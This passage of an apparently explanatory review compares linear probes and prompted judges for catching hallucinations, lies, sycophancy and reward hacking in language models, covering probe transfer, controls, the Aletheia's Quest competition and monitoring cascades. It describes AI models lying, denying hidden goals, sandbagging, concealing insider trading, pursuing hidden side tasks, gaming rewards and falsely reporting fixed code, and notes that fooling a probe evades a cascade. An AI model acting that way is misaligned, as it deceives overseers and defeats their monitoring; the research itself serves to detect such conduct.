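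The labels in that study recorded whether the model had been told to answer honestly or to lie. According to the same summary, 29–41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been lies, because the models sometimes answered correctly anyway. A near-perfect score on such labels suggests that the probes detected the instruction, which an observer that receives only the answer would not see.

### From one task to another

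Rathmayr and colleagues also tested their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval, another hallucination dataset, without retraining them. The ranges cover the four observers.

| Task | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summarisation | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | Not in the dataset | 0.682–0.804 |

Question answering transferred well, and three of the four observers did better on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. RAGTruth has no dialogue, which may explain the weak result on dialogue, but scores also fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on summaries, which RAGTruth does include. Datasets for the same kind of task can still differ in their documents, errors and labelling rules. An insurer that trained a probe on answers to customers should test it again before using it on summaries of claims. The default threshold was also further off on HaluEval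 than on RAGTruth.

Transfer was more uneven for lying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets.

One dataset contains sycophantic lies. The model answered a science question, then answered it again after a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. A response counts as a lie if the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the expert. In the honest responses, the expert happened to favour the model's first answer. The model agrees with the expert in both the lies and the honest responses, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

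In the other dataset, the model is told to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. A probe trained on it scored only about 0.28 on the ordinary true and false statements. Much of that reversal comes from the labels, because the probe had learned to give true statements the higher score and the other datasets are labelled the opposite way.

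Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its weights *w*ᴬ with the weights *w*ᴮ of a probe trained on the new dataset:

similarity = *w*ᴬ · Σ*w*ᴮ / √((*w*ᴬ · Σ*w*ᴬ)(*w*ᴮ · Σ*w*ᴮ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the new dataset's hidden states, which records how their components vary together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new texts, before σ is applied. This correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary angle between the weights accounted for 56%. The insurer can't use it to avoid labelling, because it requires a probe trained on the new dataset.

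A probe trained on one kind of sycophancy can also fail to detect another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) set up conversations in which a user made a false claim or stated an opinion, the assistant disagreed, and the user pushed back. The model under test then wrote the next reply. GPT-5 labelled whether the model gave in, and a person agreed with 88 of 100 labels. The table gives AUROC for probes on each model's own internal states and for a classifier that used only the words of the replies.

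| Model | Trained on | Tested on factual claims | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual claims | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Half of each | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Same kind as the test, words only | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual claims | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half of each | 0.92 | 0.92 |
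| Llama-3.1-8B | Same kind as the test, words only | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy in much the same way and that Llama represents them separately. But each model wrote its own replies, so the difference could also come from the text of those replies. In the published examples, Gemma tells the user "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" after a false claim and "You're right to push back" after an opinion. A probe that had learned such phrases would transfer well between the two kinds. Running both models' replies through the same observer model would help distinguish the two explanations.

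An independent experiment on deception was closer to the observer setting. Five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters processed responses that Llama-3.3-70B had written in tests of role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. When probes were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, the mean across 30 tests was 0.468.

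The results behind that mean varied widely, and 11 of the 30 were below 0.5. The probes trained on role-playing did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The role-playing data are free dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so format may be part of the cause. In a follow-up with one 3-billion-parameter model, training and testing on only the last four tokens raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.577, so pooling over the whole response had evidently helped push the score below 0.5.

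### What carries over to an observer

In Baez and colleagues' work and the Gemma 3 study, the probes read the states of the model that had written the text. Ying and colleagues used some text that the model had written and some that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of their true and false statements, which they inserted as the model's replies, but the model itself wrote the sycophantic answers. Wang and colleagues' classifiers processed prompts from existing datasets. The five small models processed another model's responses.

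Probes can rely on surface cues even when the text is supplied, so this problem does not require access to the generator's own states. An observer probe may be even more prone to it, because all its evidence about the generator's behaviour comes from the text. Results from own-state probes are a less certain guide to observer probes when the label depends on something outside the text. In the sycophancy test by Ying and colleagues, an observer without the model's first answer would have to infer from the science question whether the model had changed its answer.

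The choice of observer may also affect transfer. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four kinds of true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies with the base version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 with the chat version.

### Varied data, better directions, narrower probes

The most direct remedy is to train on more varied examples. In the Gemma 3 study, the team added four styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. Average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest model, whose probe had previously done no better than guessing. The hidden states already contained a usable signal, but the probe trained on narrower data had not isolated it.

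Training on a mixture of tasks also helped. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains, it did well on every domain, including both kinds of lying that the narrower probes had failed on. Baez and colleagues found that training on a mixture of the two kinds of sycophancy matched or slightly beat training on the tested kind alone.

These successes are mostly on kinds of text that were in the training mixture, and Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may still escape a broadly trained detector. More varied training data does not always help, either. When Li, Yang and colleagues retrained their harmfulness probe on ten languages, its average AUROC on requests that switch between languages fell by 0.006.

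Training examples can also come in pairs that differ only in the property of interest. *The Illusion of Intent* pairs harmless and malicious prompts that share their vocabulary, so that counting words can't separate them. In a small pilot, training on these pairs made probes more robust on such pairs. The insurer could make similar pairs by taking a sound answer and changing 30 days to 60. O'Neill and colleagues warned that planted errors may have telltale patterns of their own, so they should be used alongside natural errors, not instead of them.

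Another approach restricts the directions a probe can use. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the hidden states for each character and found the three directions along which these averages varied most. They then gave an ordinary probe only the position of each response in the real datasets along those three directions.

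The restricted probes transferred better than full-width ones for most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where transfer had been weak. Some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The sycophancy datasets again fell into two groups, with good transfer within each group and poor transfer between them. The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples each, so the individual results are uncertain. The method also depends on choosing suitable characters, and it is unclear which characters would represent an unsupported claim about an insurance policy.

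*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* starts from the principal components of the training data, as the Grounding Probe does, but keeps only those that a language model rates as likely to transfer, based on the texts that score highest and lowest on each. On Llama-3.1-8B, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and a much better-informed one on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on sandbagging. The components the ordinary probe relied on most seemed to encode surface features of its training data. The Grounding Probe's projection has no step to exclude a common stylistic cue.

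Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose using several narrow probes instead of one general probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to be either honest or deceptive, then presented it with simple factual statements as its own replies. They trained each probe to classify which instruction the model had received. Different instructions described different kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the choice of layer.

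Across ten deception datasets, the probe trained with the standard instruction had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement instruction, chosen on separate validation data, raised the average by 0.032. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, which is below chance, while the best specialised probe scored 0.697.

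The larger gain is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each specialised probe by its score on the same dataset they reported. With 23 instructions to choose from, some would score well by chance. But experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of the gain is achievable when the type of deception is known beforehand. Probes trained on examples from each dataset still did far better, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, although these scores may partly reflect dataset-specific cues.

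False alarms also add up when several narrow probes run together. If the insurer ran five probes, one for wrong figures, another for wrong products and so on, and each independently flagged 5% of sound answers, together they would flag about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). To keep the total at 5%, each probe could flag only about 1%, so it would catch a smaller share of errors.

### Controls for a sound study

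The most informative control is a bag-of-words classifier trained on the same labels and the same split of the data. The usual version, TF-IDF, counts each word in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. Logistic regression then learns one weight per word. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal information only as far as it beats the strongest baseline of this kind:

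added value = probe's score − best score without hidden states

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows why a word-count control matters when comparing probes with zero-shot judges. In its experiment, one AI agent presses another, based on Qwen3-32B, to reveal a secret. A probe on the Qwen agent's hidden states predicted which output would leak the secret with an AUROC of 0.98, while Jev, judging zero-shot from the transcript, scored 0.75. A bag-of-words classifier trained on the same labels as the probe scored 0.96, so labelled examples were enough to gain 0.21 of the probe's 0.23 lead. Without this control, the whole lead might seem to come from the hidden states.

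The added value varies widely between tasks. The emotion result in the table comes from *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which sorted descriptions into ten emotions.

| Task | Probe | Word counts | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret about to leak, AUROC | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Factual sycophancy in Gemma, AUROC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Opinion sycophancy in Llama, AUROC | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
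| Ten emotions, accuracy | 63.6% | 54.6% | 9 points |
| Harmful requests from a new source (Li, Yang and colleagues), AUROC | 0.873–0.886 | 0.607 | 0.27–0.28 |

The probe may use more than word counts even if its score is close to the word-count baseline's. Two classifiers can reach the same score using different information, and a score of 0.97 leaves little room for improvement. Harmful requests from a new source are a clearer test, because the vocabulary learned from the old source no longer helped much. A study therefore needs to test the word-count baseline on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

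Several other controls cost little:

- **Simple text features.** *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares its probes with classifiers based on words, word pairs, short character sequences and the number of characters alone.
- **Shuffled labels.** A probe trained on random labels should score at chance. In the emotion study it got 10.6%, where guessing gives 10%.
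- **Word vectors before the first layer.** A probe on these has no information about context. In the emotion study it reached 54.5%, almost the same as word counts.
- **Splits by content.** All versions of a question or document should stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Li, Yang and colleagues found repeated requests on both sides in their earlier experiments, along with item numbers that correlated with the labels, and ran a new study without them.
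- **Comparisons within a group.** Raghav compared outputs only within the same scenario and round of conversation, so a detector that knew nothing else would score exactly 0.5.
- **New sources, tasks and styles.** Results should appear separately for each, since an average can hide a reversed ranking.

Comparing within a group also helps to separate topic from behaviour. Li, Yang and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a prompt whether Llama would respond unsafely, and it scored 0.983. A probe that only recognised harmful requests could also have done well on that test. But their probe still scored 0.973 on harmful requests alone, so it also distinguished the requests Llama would refuse from those it would answer. The probe used Llama's own states, and a probe on another model's states might not predict Llama's refusals as well.

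### Do prompted judges share the weakness?

A zero-shot judge isn't trained on the insurer's data, so it can't learn that unsupported answers there tend to contain "usually". But it has biases from its own training, including the sensitivity to wording, order and length described earlier, and these can also push it below chance. When Rathmayr and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5 3B to check descriptions of structured records, its AUROC was 0.421.

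Judges may also disagree about what counts as the behaviour. Li, Yang and colleagues had three open models label sycophantic responses and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 between the two general-purpose models, but only 0.24 and 0.28 between each of them and the safety classifier Llama Guard. Changing the judge could therefore change the results as much as moving a probe to a new dataset.

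Still, judges' performance seems less likely to drop sharply when the data change. Jev did not depend on labels in the comparisons on emotions, and GPT-5.4's performance apparently fell much less than the trained detector's when agents' reasoning was missing. In the language-switching test by Li, Yang and colleagues, where the probes performed near chance, detectors that used the models' responses won nine of 12 comparisons and tied the other three.

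The insurer can test both methods on its own data without collecting new labels. It could rewrite a few hundred labelled answers in a different style, check that the facts have not changed, and run both versions through the probe and the judge. A detector that responds to the facts should give both versions of an answer nearly the same score.

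## What is lost when the probe does not read the generator's own states?

If the policy gives customers 30 days to file a claim and the insurer's model writes that they have 60, an observer that has the policy document can detect the error from the text. The text alone can't show whether the model misread the policy or represented the deadline correctly and wrote 60 anyway. A probe on the model's own states might distinguish the two cases, but the insurer's vendor doesn't provide those states.

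The loss seems small for unsupported claims, since observers detected hallucinations about as well as detectors that used the generator's own states. Lies are harder to detect without those states, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the generator believed.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) divides the statements a model believes to be false into contextual and introspective falsehoods. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript. In an example from *Red Team* (2026), Cadenza Labs' call for lie-detection datasets, a model sees its tests fail and then reports, "I fixed the code, it runs now." The full transcript contains all the evidence an observer needs. An introspective falsehood, such as a model's denial that it has a hidden goal, can be labelled only with further knowledge of the model, for example the answer it gives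 when nobody is pressing it to lie.

If two generators write the same text in the same context and only one is lying, the observer's hidden states are identical for both, so the probe gives both the same score. The AUROC on such pairs is therefore 0.5 for any observer, and a prompted judge has the same limit. The generators' own states can still differ, because their weights differ.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two fine-tuned models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had been trained to pursue it. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe on their own states separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

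Sometimes an observer lacks only context that the insurer could supply. Suppose the insurer's agent tells a customer that it has forwarded a claim form. The insurer can't inspect the agent's hidden states, but it has a log of every tool the agent used. If the transcript includes that log, the observer can check the statement against it.

### What internal access adds to the text

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported some of the strongest results for probes that read the generator's own states in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, using either contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive or simple role-playing scenarios. The tests included scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged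 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

The detection rates may be too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average token score. When they set the threshold from whole responses, the detection rate on the role-playing data fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect AUROC.

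The high AUROCs also don't show that a detector needs hidden states for this task. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that the deception in their datasets is visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning. A text judge could therefore have caught much of it.

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), proposed a measure of what internal access adds:

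boost = score of a monitor with text and probe readings − score of a monitor with text alone

Parrack and colleagues measured how much a text monitor's score improves when it also receives the probe's reading for each token. If the score rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the boost is 0.02, whatever the probe scores by itself. They found "weak but encouraging" boosts from existing probes. According to Natarajan and colleagues' summary of the work, the probes also often flagged harmless fiction and role-play.

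*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports a larger gain from hidden states. Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters were instructed either to be honest or to lie, and a user then asked them whether a statement was true. Small neural networks classified the replies. With 3,000 training transcripts, their average AUROC was 0.90 without hidden states and 0.98 with those from the layer closest to the output. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

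That gap probably overstates the advantage of full access over a good text judge. The networks received the text only as compressed word counts, so they couldn't check whether a statement was true. The hidden states may also have carried traces of the instruction to lie, which the networks didn't receive as text. AUROC with full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies missing from the training data.

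Hollinsworth and colleagues used much stronger text monitors. In 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, an AI agent works on an ordinary task and, in some runs, also follows an instruction to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, software inserts the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fills in the agent's reply, once with "Yes" and once with "No". The difference between the probe's scores for the two replies measures suspicion. The text monitors receive the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt.

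The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena, another set of agent tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the share of steps flagged after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for one probe than for a monitor based on Kimi K3.

The strongest of these probes are nonlinear designs that combine six layers and many tokens, and one is a small transformer. When the agent was Kimi K3, an average of linear probes reached 0.89, while the two nonlinear designs reached 0.98. The agents' states may again have carried the hidden instruction that the text monitors lacked. The study also can't show how the probes compare with the strongest closed models, because providers blocked many requests to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

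### Reward hacking from the inside

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports similar success with agents that cheat. The researchers used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in the hidden states that accompanies reward hacking. They report that their probes caught hacks that language models reading the agents' reasoning missed, and generalised well beyond their training data. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models' internal workings, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

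The team found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three open models on three agent benchmarks. The team's examples of reward hacking include copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests. These cover a broader range of behaviour than the hollow solutions and stolen answer keys in *Terminal Wrench*, so the rates are not comparable with results from that dataset.

To find out what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage describes manufacturers designing computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. The model hadn't written that passage or cheated, so processing text about cheating was evidently enough to activate the direction. An observer that processes another agent's transcript might therefore show a similar signal. But the direction may also respond to cheating as a topic, which could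 cause false alarms when an agent only discusses cheating.

### Lies instilled by training

Cooney and colleagues tested lies that don't come from an instruction in the model's context. They fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, giving each a hidden behaviour that it denies when asked. One version assumes the user is female and uses feminine French word endings, but tells the user it has no information about their gender.

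Own-state probes did much worse on these models than on models instructed to lie. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe that reads the model's state as it answers "did you lie in the last message?". Part of the drop comes from poor thresholds, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75. A GPT-5.5 Pro judge with access to the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the team had kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favoured the judge.

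The same judge did badly when there was no reasoning to read. In a separate test, 32 models answered trivia questions after instructions to be honest or to lie. Four of them, Llama-3.3-70B and three Gemma models, don't write out their reasoning first. On these four, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.52–0.60, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.74–0.84. The judge beat that probe on each of the other 28. A wrong trivia answer without reasoning can look like an honest mistake, and the team counted a reply as a lie only if the judge rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10.

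Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with the hidden behaviours, using larger probes and more varied training data. They tested the seven types that Cooney and colleagues had created and one of their own. With the models' reasoning removed, AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender secrets, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics. The earlier failures therefore don't show that the models' states lack information about these behaviours.

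Hidden states added little to the information in the models' output probabilities. When the team asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies, the median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. This method still requires access to the generator, because another model's probabilities wouldn't reveal which goal the generator had learned in training.

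### Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for inspecting large open models, ran a competition called Aletheia's Quest to test how much internal access adds to lie detection. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams created the datasets in advance. A statement counted as a lie if the model believed it was false. Belief was measured by whether the model answered consistently in contexts without direct pressure to lie.

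The research group EleutherAI (2026) described its entry. The suspect models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super families and had 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some were fine-tuned to lie in different styles, and one of these called Somalia "a delicious type of pasta". In the text track, detectors could process the conversation, question the suspect model and use a smaller trusted model, Qwen3.5 9B, as a judge. In a second track, they could also use the suspect model's hidden states and output probabilities. Detectors had no internet access and at most 30 minutes for each set of 400 conversations. Thirty teams signed up, and 19 submitted entries.

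The table gives AUROC on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus, averaged over the three model families.

| Detector | Access | Iris | Notus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | Text | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best probe | Internal | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI | Text | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI | Internal | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The baseline judge's lead over the baseline probe comes almost entirely from Iris, which the judge nearly solved. Both did little better than guessing on Notus. The probe's results on Iris varied widely, from 0.475 on Nemotron to 0.950 on Qwen.

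EleutherAI's text method used the permitted 9-billion-parameter judge but divided its work into steps. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a plain list of claims, removing hedging and persona. Finally, it decided twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the options in opposite orders. This design raised the average AUROC by 0.168 over the baseline judge.

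Internal access added another 0.019, and most of that gain may not have come from hidden states. EleutherAI showed the suspect model its own conversation as if for an outside audit, asked whether the reply was honest, and used the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It added a linear probe only for conversations that involved tools and contained no claims the judge could check. Another team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.95 in the text track and 0.97 with internal access, a similar difference.

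These are validation scores, and teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes, so they may have tuned their methods to the two datasets. Hidden test sets decided the final ranking. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) also questions whether the official hidden states for the Qwen models came from the fine-tuned versions, because of a correction to the competition's starter kit on 22 July. If they came from the base model, probes on those states were in effect observer probes.

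Team JSR deliberately entered an observer probe in the internal-access track. Its *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* is a linear classifier on the hidden states of the trusted Qwen3.5 9B, not those of the suspect. Comparing it with a probe on the suspect's own states, using the same conversations and training labels, would directly measure what is lost by reading another model's states.

After the competition, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a broader collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets, but on at least one it scored deceptive replies significantly lower than honest ones.

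*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers one explanation for such reversals. In its experiment, a model holds a secret bit that it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the model's answer always matches the secret bit, so a probe trained only on those conversations may learn to predict the answer instead of the bit. With rivals, that probe would rank every case backwards. Adding correctly labelled conversations with rivals to the training data rules out this mistake. Access to the generator's states therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe has found the generator's belief.

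### Why factual lies favour a knowledgeable judge

EleutherAI suspects that text judges did so well because most of the competition's lies concerned facts about the world. A judge can flag the claim that Somalia is a pasta if it has learned that Somalia is a country. It doesn't need direct evidence of what the suspect believed, because language models are trained on much of the same text and tend to learn the same facts.

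EleutherAI tested this shortcut in a small experiment. It asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that the model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. It then paired all 120 with the same reply, in which the model apologises and says it doesn't know the answer. The reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest.

Three judges from different model families separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, although the replies were identical. Qwen3.5 9B's ability to answer a question correctly was an even better predictor of the label, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When lies and honest replies were compared only among questions the judge knew, or only among those it did not, the judges' ability to spot lies was indistinguishable from chance. The judges had apparently used their own knowledge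 to estimate what Gemma knew.

An observer probe might benefit in the same way, since its observer has also learned many facts, but EleutherAI didn't test one on these questions. The shortcut is less useful when the suspect has learned more than the judge, or when the lie concerns the suspect's own goals or past actions. EleutherAI also expects trouble with long agent tasks, where a model may mislead by omission without making any clearly false claim.

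The judge's training can matter too. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Chinese models on politically sensitive questions because text monitors built on other Chinese models might share the same censorship. Their probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled the answers by judging their text, so a text judge with different training could evidently detect these falsehoods too.

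### When the generator may not know either

Having written a text doesn't necessarily help a model judge it. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families. Models detected lies better when the prompt presented the conversation as a transcript for an outside evaluator than when they were asked, "Did you lie?" Fine-tuning Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data, but AUROC reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. Larger models often did better with a prompt alone.

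Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes have no access to the cause of its answer. In one of their settings, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the correct option. It then picks a starred option that is wrong and gives a plausible reason that doesn't mention the star. If the computation that produces the explanation doesn't use the information that determined the choice, the model is inventing a reason without concealing anything. A probe on the states that produce the explanation might then find no sign of a lie.

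The probe's weak result on the model that deliberately does badly at mathematics may have a similar explanation. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that, despite its training, this model may not believe that it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the context included an example of the behaviour.

These cases make it hard to know whether a detector has failed or the label is wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't distinguish strategic deception from simpler behaviour without making claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They think such claims are difficult at best, and perhaps impossible, to settle for current models.

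Simpler lies are also hard to label. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, about 25% changed. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check a dataset in which Llama-3.3-70B answers questions that could help someone cause harm. The checking model's output contradicted 34% of the labels for lies. Goyal and colleagues' probes scored 0.49 on the Llama part of that dataset, so wrong labels may explain some of the probes' failure.

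The insurer can avoid this problem by checking answers against documents, because a reviewer can decide whether the policy supports a 60-day deadline without reading the model's internal states.

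## What do probes and prompted judges cost, and when should they be combined?

A probe takes more compute to run without access to the generator's hidden states. A company that serves its own model already computes those states, so a probe on them adds almost nothing. An outside party, such as an insurer, has to run a separate observer model over every answer, which takes a full forward pass even though the observer generates no text.

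### The price of a verdict

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on blocking requests for help with weapons, estimates that an own-state probe adds little computation. A linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate checker needs about 8 billion. The second figure uses the rule of thumb that each token takes two operations per weight. By the same rule, the Grounding Probe's largest observer needs about 28 billion operations per token before the probe can compute a score.

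Measured delays show the same contrast. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that copying out one layer's states from a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a single request and 0.067% to eight requests processed at once. Rathmayr and colleagues timed the whole forward pass of their observers on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, at 60 milliseconds per answer for the 3B model, about 120 for the 7B and 8B models, and 198 for the 14B model.

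Asking one of those observers for a one-word verdict also takes a single forward pass, so the probe is more accurate than that judge but no faster. The probe saves money only when it replaces a larger judge or one that writes out its reasoning.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) give current prices for such judges in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, where they timed 120 judgements per model. The observers' costs in the table are illustrative and assume that an A100 rents for $2 an hour and is always in use.

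| Checker | Time per verdict | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 1.89 s | $12.18 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.55 s | $0.39 |
| Jev, which returns only probabilities | 0.15 s | $0.044 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.198 s | about $0.11 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.060 s | about $0.03 |

The two studies used different texts, and the judges' times include network delay, so only large differences are meaningful. A probe on the 14B observer would cost about a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra, but more than Jev. A rented processor costs the same when idle, so an insurer with few answers to check would pay more per answer than the table shows.

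Belenky and colleagues report a larger ratio, with their detector 1,000 to 100,000 times cheaper than a GPT-5.4 judge, but they measured the two costs differently. They estimated the detector's cost from the electricity a laptop uses, without the hardware, and the judge's from its list price. Their encoder also has only 14 million parameters, far fewer than any of the observers.

### Sending only some cases to the judge

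A cascade runs a cheap detector on everything and an expensive one on only part of the traffic. If the first stage passes on a share *f* of the texts, the average cost is

cost = first stage + *f* × second stage

If the first stage costs 0.1% as much per text as the second and passes on 5% of texts, the two stages together cost 5.1% as much as running the second stage on everything.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), on prompts that seek instructions for biological weapons. Their probe used the hidden states of the model that would answer the prompt. It kept a running average of the token scores, giving each new token half the weight, and took the highest average as the final score. Alone, the probe performed between two separate classifiers that cost about 2% and 9% as much as the main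 model. The team put the probe's cost at 0.1%, an illustrative figure because the real figures are confidential.

Putting the probe in front of a classifier as large as the main model cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some of these cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The team thinks this happened because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, so the probe dismissed many harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged.

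The second stage of this kind of cascade can only remove alarms that the probe has raised. If the probe doesn't flag a dangerous prompt, the second stage never receives it, so an attacker who learns to fool the probe gets past both. The team had not tested attacks designed to fool the probe.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on a probe's score in their study of cyberattack requests to Gemini. The probe accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash can then correct both false alarms and missed attacks among the uncertain cases. With Flash judging about 8% of cases, this cascade had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone. They also report that a cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

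Those two figures are inconsistent if every prompt costs the same, since judging 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as judging all of them. They may describe different thresholds, or the deferred prompts may have been unusually short. The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, and the team plotted its threshold sweep on the test data.

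*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a smaller saving. When the language-model monitor was better than the probe, the paper's cascades typically matched the monitor's performance at a third to a half of the cost.

Anthropic's newer system is a cascade in which a linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores before applying the sigmoid σ, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. It used about a fortieth as much computation as the team's earlier single classifier. People trying to break it spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness.

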